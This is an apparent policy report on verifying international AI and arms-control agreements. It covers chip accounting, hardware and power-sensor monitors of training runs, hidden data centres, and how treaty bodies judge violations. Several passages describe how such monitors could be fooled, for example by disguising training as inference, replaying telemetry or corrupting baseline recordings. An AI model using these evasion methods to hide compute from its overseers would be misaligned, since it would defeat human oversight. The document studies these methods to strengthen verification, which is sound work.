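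The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a conservative American think tank, argues that arms control is the wrong approach to AI because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy, which arms control was never designed to limit. This is a fair objection to limits on talent, but inspectors can count chips. The harder problem is how much else they would learn while doing so.

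### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Better technology has sometimes removed the need for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on freezing nuclear arsenals failed in 1964 partly because neither side could see enough from outside, and that the later SALT talks succeeded because satellites had improved. Daley accepts that new tools can help but warns that AI might also have the opposite effect.

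If a laboratory reported only its total chip use each week, AI tools could still combine those totals with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to estimate when it would finish its next model. Inspectors could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better tools, so a cautious government would share less.

With less data, the other side is less sure that nobody is cheating. Opponents of the agreement there can point to the remaining doubt and demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the first government still more worried about spying. Daley says something similar happened during the test ban debate. A country really could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but opponents of a comprehensive ban made the most generous assumptions about how well this would work and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying.

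Daley doesn't measure how strong this effect is, and AI could make an agreement either easier or harder to reach. A country can analyse satellite images of its rival without permission. If AI makes those images more revealing, the rival has fewer secrets left for inspectors to expose, and an agreement gets easier. The problem Daley describes arises when AI extracts more from the records that the inspected country hands over. Engineers are trying to design chips that would prove how their owners had used them without revealing anything else, but he thinks nobody has shown that this could work against a determined government.

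Daley suggests that the two countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, to find out what each method detects and what sensitive information it reveals. Scientists did this with methods for detecting underground nuclear tests, but it took two decades, and Daley says AI would need much shorter cycles. Even fast joint testing can't create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival about a large training run.

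### Oversight in 128 agreements

Most arms control agreements don't involve intrusive inspections. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups by how strictly they are overseen. In the strictest group, an independent body has the right to check what states report. In the second, states report on themselves, and in the third, they can only raise concerns with each other. The largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

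By one count, states made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

These figures come from a two-day research event at Uppsala University in Sweden in April 2026, and the categories are somewhat loose. Wan and his co-authors list SALT and the 1987 missile treaty as examples of independent verification. Under SALT, each superpower watched the other by satellite, and under the missile treaty they inspected each other, so neither treaty relied on an independent body. The zero for the 2000s is also debatable, because the 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

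A count of agreements also gives a minor regional pact the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it doesn't show whether anyone complied. An agreement without inspectors may work if violations are easy to see, as with the interwar limits on battleships. The count also leaves out agreements that states failed to reach, including those that failed because of inspections. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), the Uppsala institute that keeps the database, adds that the data don't show who in each country will turn a commitment into binding rules.

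*Trust but Quantify*, a companion study by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how much access inspectors get and whether a state can refuse them. The 1991 START treaty scored highest, at about 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored only 14 points higher on average than the others. Agreements among many states had weaker verification than those between the United States and the Soviet Union, even when the weapons were equally dangerous. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but the pattern makes sense, because two rivals of similar strength can each insist on inspecting the other, whereas a treaty open to every state has to suit its most reluctant members.

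### Persuading states to join

A state that dislikes inspections can refuse to sign. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and all three are thought to have nuclear weapons. To discourage such refusals, treaties have put non-members at a disadvantage or offered benefits to members.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not sell outsiders certain chemicals, including thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard agent. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer went further by banning trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members, and the parties later set up a fund to help poorer members replace them. Every country eventually joined. But the ozone-destroying chemicals had affordable substitutes, so governments sacrificed much less than they would by giving up a weapon they thought they needed. Trade restrictions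 haven't brought Egypt, Israel or North Korea into the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The NPT promises its members help with civilian nuclear technology, but that gives states less reason to join if they can get the same help by holding out. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell to India, even though it had tested nuclear bombs and still refused to join the treaty. This showed other countries that an important enough holdout might get the benefits anyway.

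Access to advanced chips is the obvious inducement for an AI agreement. Few countries could replace them, so refusing to sell to non-members would hurt those countries. The United States already restricts sales to China and could offer to relax those limits in exchange for inspections. But every chip China received would shorten its breakout time if it later left the agreement. Offering remote use of computers or approved models located abroad would be safer, because the supplier could switch off access.

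### Leaving the agreement

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, after the Soviet Union promised it nuclear power reactors. When inspectors asked to see two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste, North Korea said the sites were military and refused. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The treaty requires three months' notice, though Finke's survey of exit clauses gives six. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate and that the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

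An AI agreement could reduce this danger by requiring a country that leaves to return or disable any chips it obtained as a member. The country might refuse, so its partners would want their own way to disable the chips.

Removing the right to leave wouldn't solve the problem, because governments may refuse to join an agreement they can't leave. In the 1963 test ban talks, the United States gave up its proposal to allow peaceful explosions in return for a withdrawal clause. Finke argues that a government that can't legally leave is also more likely to cheat. The notice period should reflect how quickly a country can rearm. The 1922 naval treaty required two years' notice, which was reasonable for battleships but would be far too long for AI.

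Finke proposes that an agreement on frontier AI last five years. During that time a new organisation would work out under what conditions development could safely resume. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier only because of extraordinary events, and would have to give four months' notice.

He includes this exit mainly because a capable country might stay outside the agreement, and he would drop the exit if there were no such country. This is a good reason to bring in from the start every country that could build frontier AI, since each one left outside gives the members a reason to leave.

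A fixed end date also has a drawback. Companies that expect the limits to lapse can use the fifth year to prepare for a race, as Finke acknowledges. They could stockpile data and design training runs to start the day after the limits end. The negotiators would need to settle the renewal well before the limits end.

### Starting without the major powers

Willing states can make an agreement without waiting for the most reluctant ones. In 2007 a group of states led by Norway gave up on restricting cluster munitions through the CCW. They agreed on the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes instead of requiring consensus, and included campaign groups. Wan, Tefera and their co-authors count 111 states in the resulting treaty.

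The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions openly since 2022. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty, because it feared a Russian attack. Wan, Tefera and their co-authors think the treaty has still damaged the reputation of countries that use the weapons. It's hard to tell how much that matters to a country at war, but the members have destroyed their own stocks.

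A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could do some good even without Russia, and its supporters may prefer it to two more years of talks in the CCW. The treaty would be most vulnerable among members in Lithuania's position, those that expect to fight a country outside it.

A coalition without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the large-scale AI training runs that matter. It could still have influence if it included the countries that supply the chip industry. The Netherlands could refuse to sell lithography machines, and Taiwan and South Korea could withhold chips and memory. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection, so they probably wouldn't do this if the United States objected.

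### Which states have to be inside

Any agreement on training has to include the United States and China, because either could continue training alone and neither would stop for long while the other continued. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter almost as much because they control essential steps in making chips. Japan and Germany supply important equipment and materials.

Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO. That would include the Netherlands and Germany but leave out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so an outsider might still be able to buy advanced chips and memory. These three countries are more important for a limit on training than most of NATO.

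The supplier countries could accept lighter checks than the two main rivals. They could report how many chips or machines they made and who bought them, which would reveal much less than inspecting a running data centre. Other countries with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, could admit inspectors as a condition of buying chips. The most intrusive inspections would then mostly involve the United States and China, and the Cold War record suggests that two rivals can sometimes accept such inspections.

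A treaty on autonomous weapons would need a larger group, because Ukraine, Turkey, Iran, Israel and many others make armed drones. It would also need Russia, whose army is one of the most likely to use autonomous weapons. An agreement on AI training could probably survive without Russia for some years, because Russia has so few advanced chips.

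## Detecting violations by states

If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs and let each other's inspectors in, the inspectors would have four tasks, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere. They would have to confirm that the declared computing work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there were no undeclared data centres. They would need to know where the chips are to do any of this.

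### Counting the chips

In chip accounting, factories report each chip they make, sellers report who bought it, and owners report where they installed it and when they scrapped it. The number of chips ever made, minus those destroyed, should equal the number that inspectors can locate. Any shortfall is the most that a violator could have hidden.

The shortfall in tracking existing chips is large. *How to Catch a GPU* uses figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and the remainder to small companies and unknown buyers. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and the large data centres that Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the chips.

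According to *How to Catch a GPU*, further research could reduce the number of unexplained chips to roughly a million. If each matched an H100, a million chips working together could complete a frontier training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. The unexplained chips are probably scattered among many owners, but inspectors couldn't rule out a large secret cluster until they had found most of them. Epoch AI relied on public information, so inspectors with access to sales and customs records should do better.

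Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample of those declared. Suppose an operator declares a million chips but has secretly removed 1% of them, or 10,000. Inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen chips have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, chance of finding at least one missing. They would need serial numbers that are hard to fake, and cameras to stop the operator from moving chips between sites before each visit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that governments could start such inspections immediately if they allowed physical access. However, sampling can't reveal chips that were never declared.

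Chips could also report their own locations. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time the reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within four milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key to show that no other computer had answered for it. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of the same report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from a current chip and fake its location. Chips would therefore need better protection against tampering before rival governments could rely on this method.

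### Six layers of checks

Counting the chips in a data centre doesn't show what they are computing. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, three technical and three based on people. They argue that any one layer could verify compliance by itself if governments built it fully, with the others as backups.

| Layer | What inspectors would use | State of development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records that each chip makes of its own work | Basic versions exist, but skilled attackers can probably break them |
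| Network taps | Copies of a sample of the data that passes between chips | Needs development, and the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with the declared work | Researchers demonstrated parts of it on single chips in 2026 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Ready to start |
| Interviews | Staff's answers to agreed questions | Ready to start |
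| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use |

Security features in the chips would give inspectors the most direct view of the chips' work, but such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in certain Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers can't fix some flaws once a chip is made, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Some of these features could also enforce an agreement by blocking forbidden work.

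### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can test an operator's description of a training run by repeating parts of the run. During training, the operator saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and keeps the data used in between. Inspectors pick some intervals at random. They use a computer they trust to repeat the training from the saved weights on the same data, then compare the result with the next saved copy. The two rarely match exactly, because large clusters round their sums slightly differently each time, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error. A dishonest operator might be able to forge records that fit within that margin, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries among the unsolved problems.

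Suppose an operator divides a run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 5% of them. Inspectors who repeat 60 intervals have a 95% chance of catching at least one false one. Repeating 60 intervals would take 1,000 trusted H100s about 42 hours for a run of 10²⁴ operations, and more than two years for a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶. Using 100,000 intervals would shorten the work, because inspectors would still need to repeat only 60, but the operator would have to store a hundred times as many copies of the model.

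An honest description of one run doesn't rule out a second, secret one. Inspectors would therefore add up the chip time that all declared work required and compare it with the total available. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If declared work accounts for 70 million, the other two million would be enough for about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is nearly three times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, although less than 3% of the chip time is unaccounted for. The same gap would be too small to break a limit of 10²⁶ operations. A low limit therefore requires extremely accurate accounting.

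### Measuring power and network traffic

Sensors outside a chip could show whether it was doing something its operator hadn't declared. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current while the chip trained and ran 17 open-weight models, and while it did 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of recording, their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had no earlier recordings of.

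Training leaves a recognisable trace in a chip's power draw. The chip updates the weights after each step, and because this mostly involves moving data in and out of memory, it briefly draws less power.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, including slowing it down and mixing it with ordinary use of the model. The software recognised at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, even though the examples it learned from never included the disguise being tested. It recognised only 48–88% for the fourth, which updates a small part of the model amid other work. Adding a rule that looks for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced the operator's training speed by 28% to 69%.

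Chips already measure their own power use and temperature, so governments would not need to install sensors. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings to recognise training with about 98% accuracy, but detection fell to 43% against the hardest disguise. The larger problem is that the operator controls the software that reads the values and, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, could replay readings from permitted work.

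Both studies used examples of training to develop their software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current of a chip doing only permitted work, and his monitor raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among periods of inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

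The original recording is the weak point, because inspectors have to make it on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that if training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm's threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training entirely and showed no sign of a fault. A test with openly run training wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the monitor still detected that. Inspectors would need full control of the chips while they made the recording.

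These results are encouraging, but the two experiments with outside sensors each used a single chip, and Kimpson's used a tiny model. He also didn't test an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise to fool the monitor. Even a perfect detector of training wouldn't show how large a run was or whether the operator had declared it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat this kind of classification as a supplement to full accounting, which might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip.

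Limiting the connections between chips would be simpler than working out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text contains little data, so the chips could still answer users' questions. To train one model together, the groups would have to exchange updates to its weights. At two bytes per weight, an update to a model with 80 billion weights is 160 gigabytes, which would take about 44 hours to send over a connection that carries one megabyte a second.

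Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check it without seeing any code. But better compression of the updates would weaken it. A group of 128 H100s could also reach 10²⁴ operations by itself in about seven and a half months, so the restriction suits a high limit on training much better than a low one.

Inspectors could also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that intercepts all of the centre's outside traffic and calculates its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. A separate secure cluster could later check the original data against the hashes and repeat the work that supposedly produced it. The device wouldn't directly stop a secret training run, but it would make it harder to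 get the finished model out unnoticed. Someone would still have to search the site for hidden transmitters and watch for people carrying disks out.

### Checking without seeing the secrets

The trusted computers that repeat the work would handle model weights and training methods, which no government wants a rival to see. Baker and colleagues suggest housing them in a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and operate the machines, so the host couldn't rig the results. The host would control the doors and cables, so nothing could leave except an agreed answer, such as pass or fail. Each pass or fail is one bit of information, so a million tests would release at most a million bits, while the weights of a frontier model take up trillions.

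A data centre shared by rival governments is still only a proposal. The UK AI Security Institute has run a smaller pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using security features in chips to test models confidentially. The pilot is useful practice, but its participants were cooperating. A government trying to hide a violation would have far more money and skill to attack the system.

Sensors and network taps could contain spying equipment, so the host also has to trust the inspectors' devices. Both sides could agree on a simple public design and take apart a random sample of the devices. If one device in 20 contained a hidden transmitter, dismantling 60 would give the host a 95% chance of finding at least one.

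### Asking the people who would know

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, and they could reveal hidden sites as well as violations at declared ones. Frontier AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If 200 people knew about a forbidden run and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. If only 20 knew, it would be 18%.

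This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but fear of punishment could silence all of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees in person at regular intervals. If everyone attends these meetings, attending doesn't mark anyone out as an informer. Employees could also check their employer's declarations and report any false ones to the inspectors. Inspectors could offer rewards, and they could look for contradictions by asking several people the same narrow questions.

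National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the permission of the state they are watching. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them, according to Baker and colleagues. A state with weak intelligence services could rely partly on those of a stronger state, although an American accusation against China would probably convince fewer governments than evidence from neutral inspectors.

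The three layers based on people all work less well against a small, loyal and closely watched team, which is less likely to produce whistleblowers, prepares better for interviews and gives spies fewer people to recruit. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, a secret project will also need fewer people. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed far more people than such a project would need, and it still stayed hidden for years after its first violations.

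### How soon the technical methods could be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) assesses what states can verify now and what they could verify after five years of serious effort. It concludes that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute but could after that effort. They would have to install purpose-built monitoring hardware and set up a data centre that both sides had checked. The paper rates a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies as impossible to verify today and perhaps possible later. It considers agreements to pool resources for a shared project already verifiable, because the institutions that run such projects usually give states enough information to show that nobody is misusing the resources.

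Harack and colleagues reach these conclusions under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that training across scattered sites works almost as well as training in one place, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty has to cover secret military and intelligence work. This makes their optimism about data centres more persuasive. But that optimism still depends on governments paying for the work, and the published experiments with outside sensors remain far from a system for a whole data centre.

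Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term. They agree that most technical methods need years of research, but argue that physical access can often substitute for them. An inspector beside the machines can see things that would otherwise require a secure chip or a specialized sensor to detect. This would help only if governments accepted much more intrusive inspections than they usually do.

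A complete halt would be easier to verify than compliance with detailed rules. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that if inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Governments could do this with existing technology, but they would lose every useful service those chips provided.

### A hidden data centre

Equipment in a declared data centre cannot detect a secret one. How large a secret data centre must be to matter depends on the limit. The table assumes H100s running at 40% of their top speed.

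| H100s | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10 months | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large chiller plant or cooling towers | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | Many times the equipment of a 10,000-chip site | 7 hours | 5 months |

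Data centres are recognisable from above mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A thousand chips need only chillers like those on many commercial buildings, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container.

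Electricity records could help inspectors find secret data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most offices and shops don't. But cold stores, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and American officials identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. Inspectors also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government running a secret programme could block.

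A state might try to hide a site underground, inside an ordinary industrial building or even under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether 100,000 H100 chips could train a model on the seabed. Power and cooling looked manageable, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run roughly every three hours, and technicians often fix such faults by hand.

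Other governments would be most likely to notice an underwater site while it was being built. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables such a site would need. Satellites can track ships and monitor shipyards. Once the site was running, its heat would usually be indistinguishable from natural variation in sea temperature. An underwater microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the site's hum, probably inside the other state's territorial waters. The hum would also sound much like that of wind farms and pumping stations.

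Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would probably prefer an underground or disguised site on land, because technicians could reach the machines and construction would attract less attention. *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if the state is actively hiding it, although it suggests that the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site in that range could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within days, and one at the upper end could complete a frontier training run within months. These estimates rest on public research, and secret intelligence methods may detect more than they suggest.

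Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. A violator can disguise a building, but it still has to obtain the chips. If the accounts show 50,000 chips missing, inspectors know something is wrong even if they don't know where the chips are. Once the parties track all new production, inspectors searching for hidden sites would mainly be looking for chips made before the agreement.

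### Combining methods and handling false alarms

Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination if they fail for different reasons. Suppose chip accounting, satellite images and whistleblowers would each reveal half of all hidden data centres. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss a site is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so together they would reveal 87.5% of sites.

One deception can defeat all three methods, however. A state might have moved chips to a military site before the agreement began. The chips might appear in no sales record, construction would be over, and only carefully vetted soldiers would work there. Suppose 40% of hidden sites are like this and none of the methods can reveal them. If each method still reveals half of all hidden sites, it must find five in six of the rest. Together the three would find nearly all of the rest, but that is only 60%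 of the total. Adding more methods that also can't detect the other 40% would make almost no difference.

Each method will also flag some ordinary sites as suspicious. The next table is again based on three independent methods that each reveal half of hidden sites, with the added assumption that each wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones.

| Inspectors investigate a site if | Hidden sites found | Ordinary sites flagged out of 1,000 |
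| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one method flags it | 87.5% | 143 |
| At least two methods flag it | 50% | 7 |
| All three methods flag it | 12.5% | About 0.1 |

If one hidden site exists among 1,000 ordinary ones, inspectors who investigated every alarm would have a good chance of finding it, but they would also investigate 143 ordinary sites. Each on-site visit could expose the host's other secrets. Inspectors could reasonably use the loosest rule to decide which satellite images or sales records to study again, but demand much stronger evidence before accusing anyone.

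Sensors on chips would produce far more alarms. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data for a reliable rate, but if each of 100,000 chips raised one that often, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. They could ignore most of them, because a secret run on 10,000 chips would set off thousands of alarms at once and keep doing so for days or weeks.

Permitted work could also set off thousands of alarms at once. When Kimpson left idle time out of the original recordings, his monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A company that introduced a new kind of model might trigger the alarm on every chip it owned. Inspectors would have to supervise a new recording each time, which would be tiresome because the industry changes its software constantly.

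### Showing that a human chose the target

Few of these methods would help with autonomous weapons, which are small, mobile and full of military secrets. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still limited after five years of effort. Armies could instead keep records that let investigators check, after an attack, whether a person chose the target.

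The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme of this kind in 2013. When an operator approves a strike, the control station saves a record of what the operator saw, the time and the command, and calculates a hash of it. The army keeps the record secret and gives the hash to an international body. If someone later claims that the weapon picked its own target, investigators ask for the record, recalculate the hash and compare it with the original hash. A mismatch would show that someone had altered the record.

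A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the army sent the hash, but not that the record was true to begin with. A computer could have pressed the approval button, or an officer could have invented the record an hour after the strike. An early deadline for sending the hash would make a record harder to invent, but enemy jamming could prevent an honest army from meeting the deadline.

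Missing records are another difficulty, because armies lose equipment and data in battle. Suppose one army lets its weapons choose the target in 20% of strikes and keeps no record of those strikes. If investigators ask for the records of ten randomly chosen strikes, there is an 89% chance that at least one record will be missing. But an honest army that accidentally loses 5% of its records would also have at least one missing 40% of the time. Investigators would need to examine many strikes to tell the two armies apart.

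Investigators would also have to match each attack to the right record. An army could deny that a drone was its own, or hand over the record of a different strike nearby. A protected serial number inside each weapon would help if investigators recovered the wreckage. The video would reveal how well the army's sensors work, so governments might let only a small neutral team view it.

The records could still help in judging how much control the operator had, since they would show how many strikes each person approved and how quickly. The cryptography is already in everyday use, but the scheme as a whole is still a proposal, and it depends on armies installing the recorders and keeping them on during a war.

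## Judging a suspected violation

Suppose inspectors find a gap in a data centre's accounts that is large enough to hide a forbidden training run. The operator blames faulty logs, and nobody has found a forbidden model. Before other countries can respond, someone has to decide whether the host country broke the agreement.

Existing treaties set out steps for judging a suspected violation. One state accuses another, and the accused state gets a chance to explain. Inspectors may then visit to establish what happened, and investigators may name who was responsible. Finally, a political body decides whether the state violated the treaty.

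### Who holds each power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to check that states aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to bombs. These safeguards give inspectors much more initiative than the CWC or the BWC does.

| Step | CWC | BWC | Nuclear safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allegation | Usually a state | A state | IAEA inspectors or a state |
| Clarification | The accused state has ten days to answer | The parties hold a consultation | The IAEA questions the state directly |
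| Inspection | Any party can demand one | No inspectors of its own | Routine visits, plus special inspections on request |
| Finding of fact | OPCW staff | No standing body | IAEA staff |
| Naming those responsible | OPCW staff, but only in Syria | No standing body | Rarely in doubt, since the state answers for its own sites |
| Formal decision | Executive Council or conference of all parties, by two-thirds | Security Council, where five states have a veto | Board of Governors, by simple majority |

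IAEA inspectors can gather evidence of a violation themselves. Revill and colleagues recount that in 1992 inspectors noticed inconsistencies in North Korea's first declaration that pointed to undeclared plutonium. The agency's 35-member board can then find a state in non-compliance, and no member has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to three, although Russia and China voted against.

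Under the BWC, states have to handle suspected violations almost entirely by themselves. In 1997 the parties held a formal consultation after Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and the outcome was ambiguous. Russia went further in 2022 and asked the Security Council to investigate American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favour, and the United States could have vetoed the investigation anyway. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack, but they need the host country's consent to enter.

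### The inspection that nobody requests

On paper, the CWC's challenge inspection is a strong tool. Any party can name a site in another party's territory, and the accused state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accused state then has up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site. It can cover sensitive equipment and restrict which rooms the inspectors see, but it can't refuse the inspection.

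No party appears to have requested a challenge inspection yet. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reviews the open cases and mentions no such inspection in connection with Syria, Ukraine, Sudan or the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. OPCW staff have had instructions since 2003 to stay ready for one, according to the OPCW (2025).

A state that requests an inspection takes a considerable risk. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site holds undeclared nerve agent, and inspectors would find it half the time if it were there. The chance that they find nothing is 20% + (80% × 50%), or 60%. That result should lower the government's confidence only to 67%, but the accused state would present it as proof of innocence. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew about the site, and the accused state could retaliate by requesting an inspection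 of one of the accuser's sites.

Governments can also act without a challenge inspection. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, the Barzah research centre, a few months earlier and reported nothing that broke the convention. An inspection would have been less dangerous than an airstrike, but Syria hid its weapons so well that inspectors could easily have found nothing.

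### How the OPCW came to name attackers in Syria

From 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission investigated whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but its mandate did not let it identify the attacker. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW body to do that. It blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

The joint body's mandate would expire unless the Security Council renewed it, and Russia vetoed three attempts to renew it in October and November 2017. If the Council had created the body without an expiry date, Russia would have needed a new resolution to close it, and Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed that resolution.

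Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 a special conference voted 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify attackers in Syria. The rules required two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106. The team set up to do this names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that party was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Its fifth report, on the Kafr Zeita attack, took 21 months.

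The OPCW's power to name attackers in Syria doesn't automatically apply elsewhere. Its experts have confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from the Ukrainian battlefield, but haven't said who used it. Arias interpreted the 2018 decision as instructing the staff to name attackers in Syria but only endorsing the practice in principle elsewhere, so members would have to decide on each new country. Britain had earlier noted in its *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that member states wanted the staff to name attackers in Ukraine under existing mandates.

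Majority voting has also caused resentment. A Chinese diplomat, Wang Daxue, complained that members now call votes by default and are abandoning the tradition of consensus, according to China Daily (2025). His complaint partly defends states that keep losing votes. Russia has now failed four times in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, most recently with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, Interfax-Ukraine reported. But the Security Council can't act on a verdict that Russia and China reject, so the old consensus had some practical value.

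### Sudan: an accusation without a finding

Sudan's army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. In January 2025 the New York Times reported that American officials believed the army had used chemical weapons against the RSF at least twice in 2024, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026). On 24 April 2025 the United States formally determined under its own law that Sudan had used chemical weapons. It announced the finding in May and imposed sanctions.

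Sudan denied the accusation. Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau requested clarification under the CWC, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Sudan told the Council that it had set up a national committee, which would investigate once it received the necessary technical information. Sudan said Washington was willing to provide that information within weeks, as allAfrica's *Le pays réaffirme son engagement envers la Convention* reported. In November 2026, Britain was still asking Sudan to complete the investigation.

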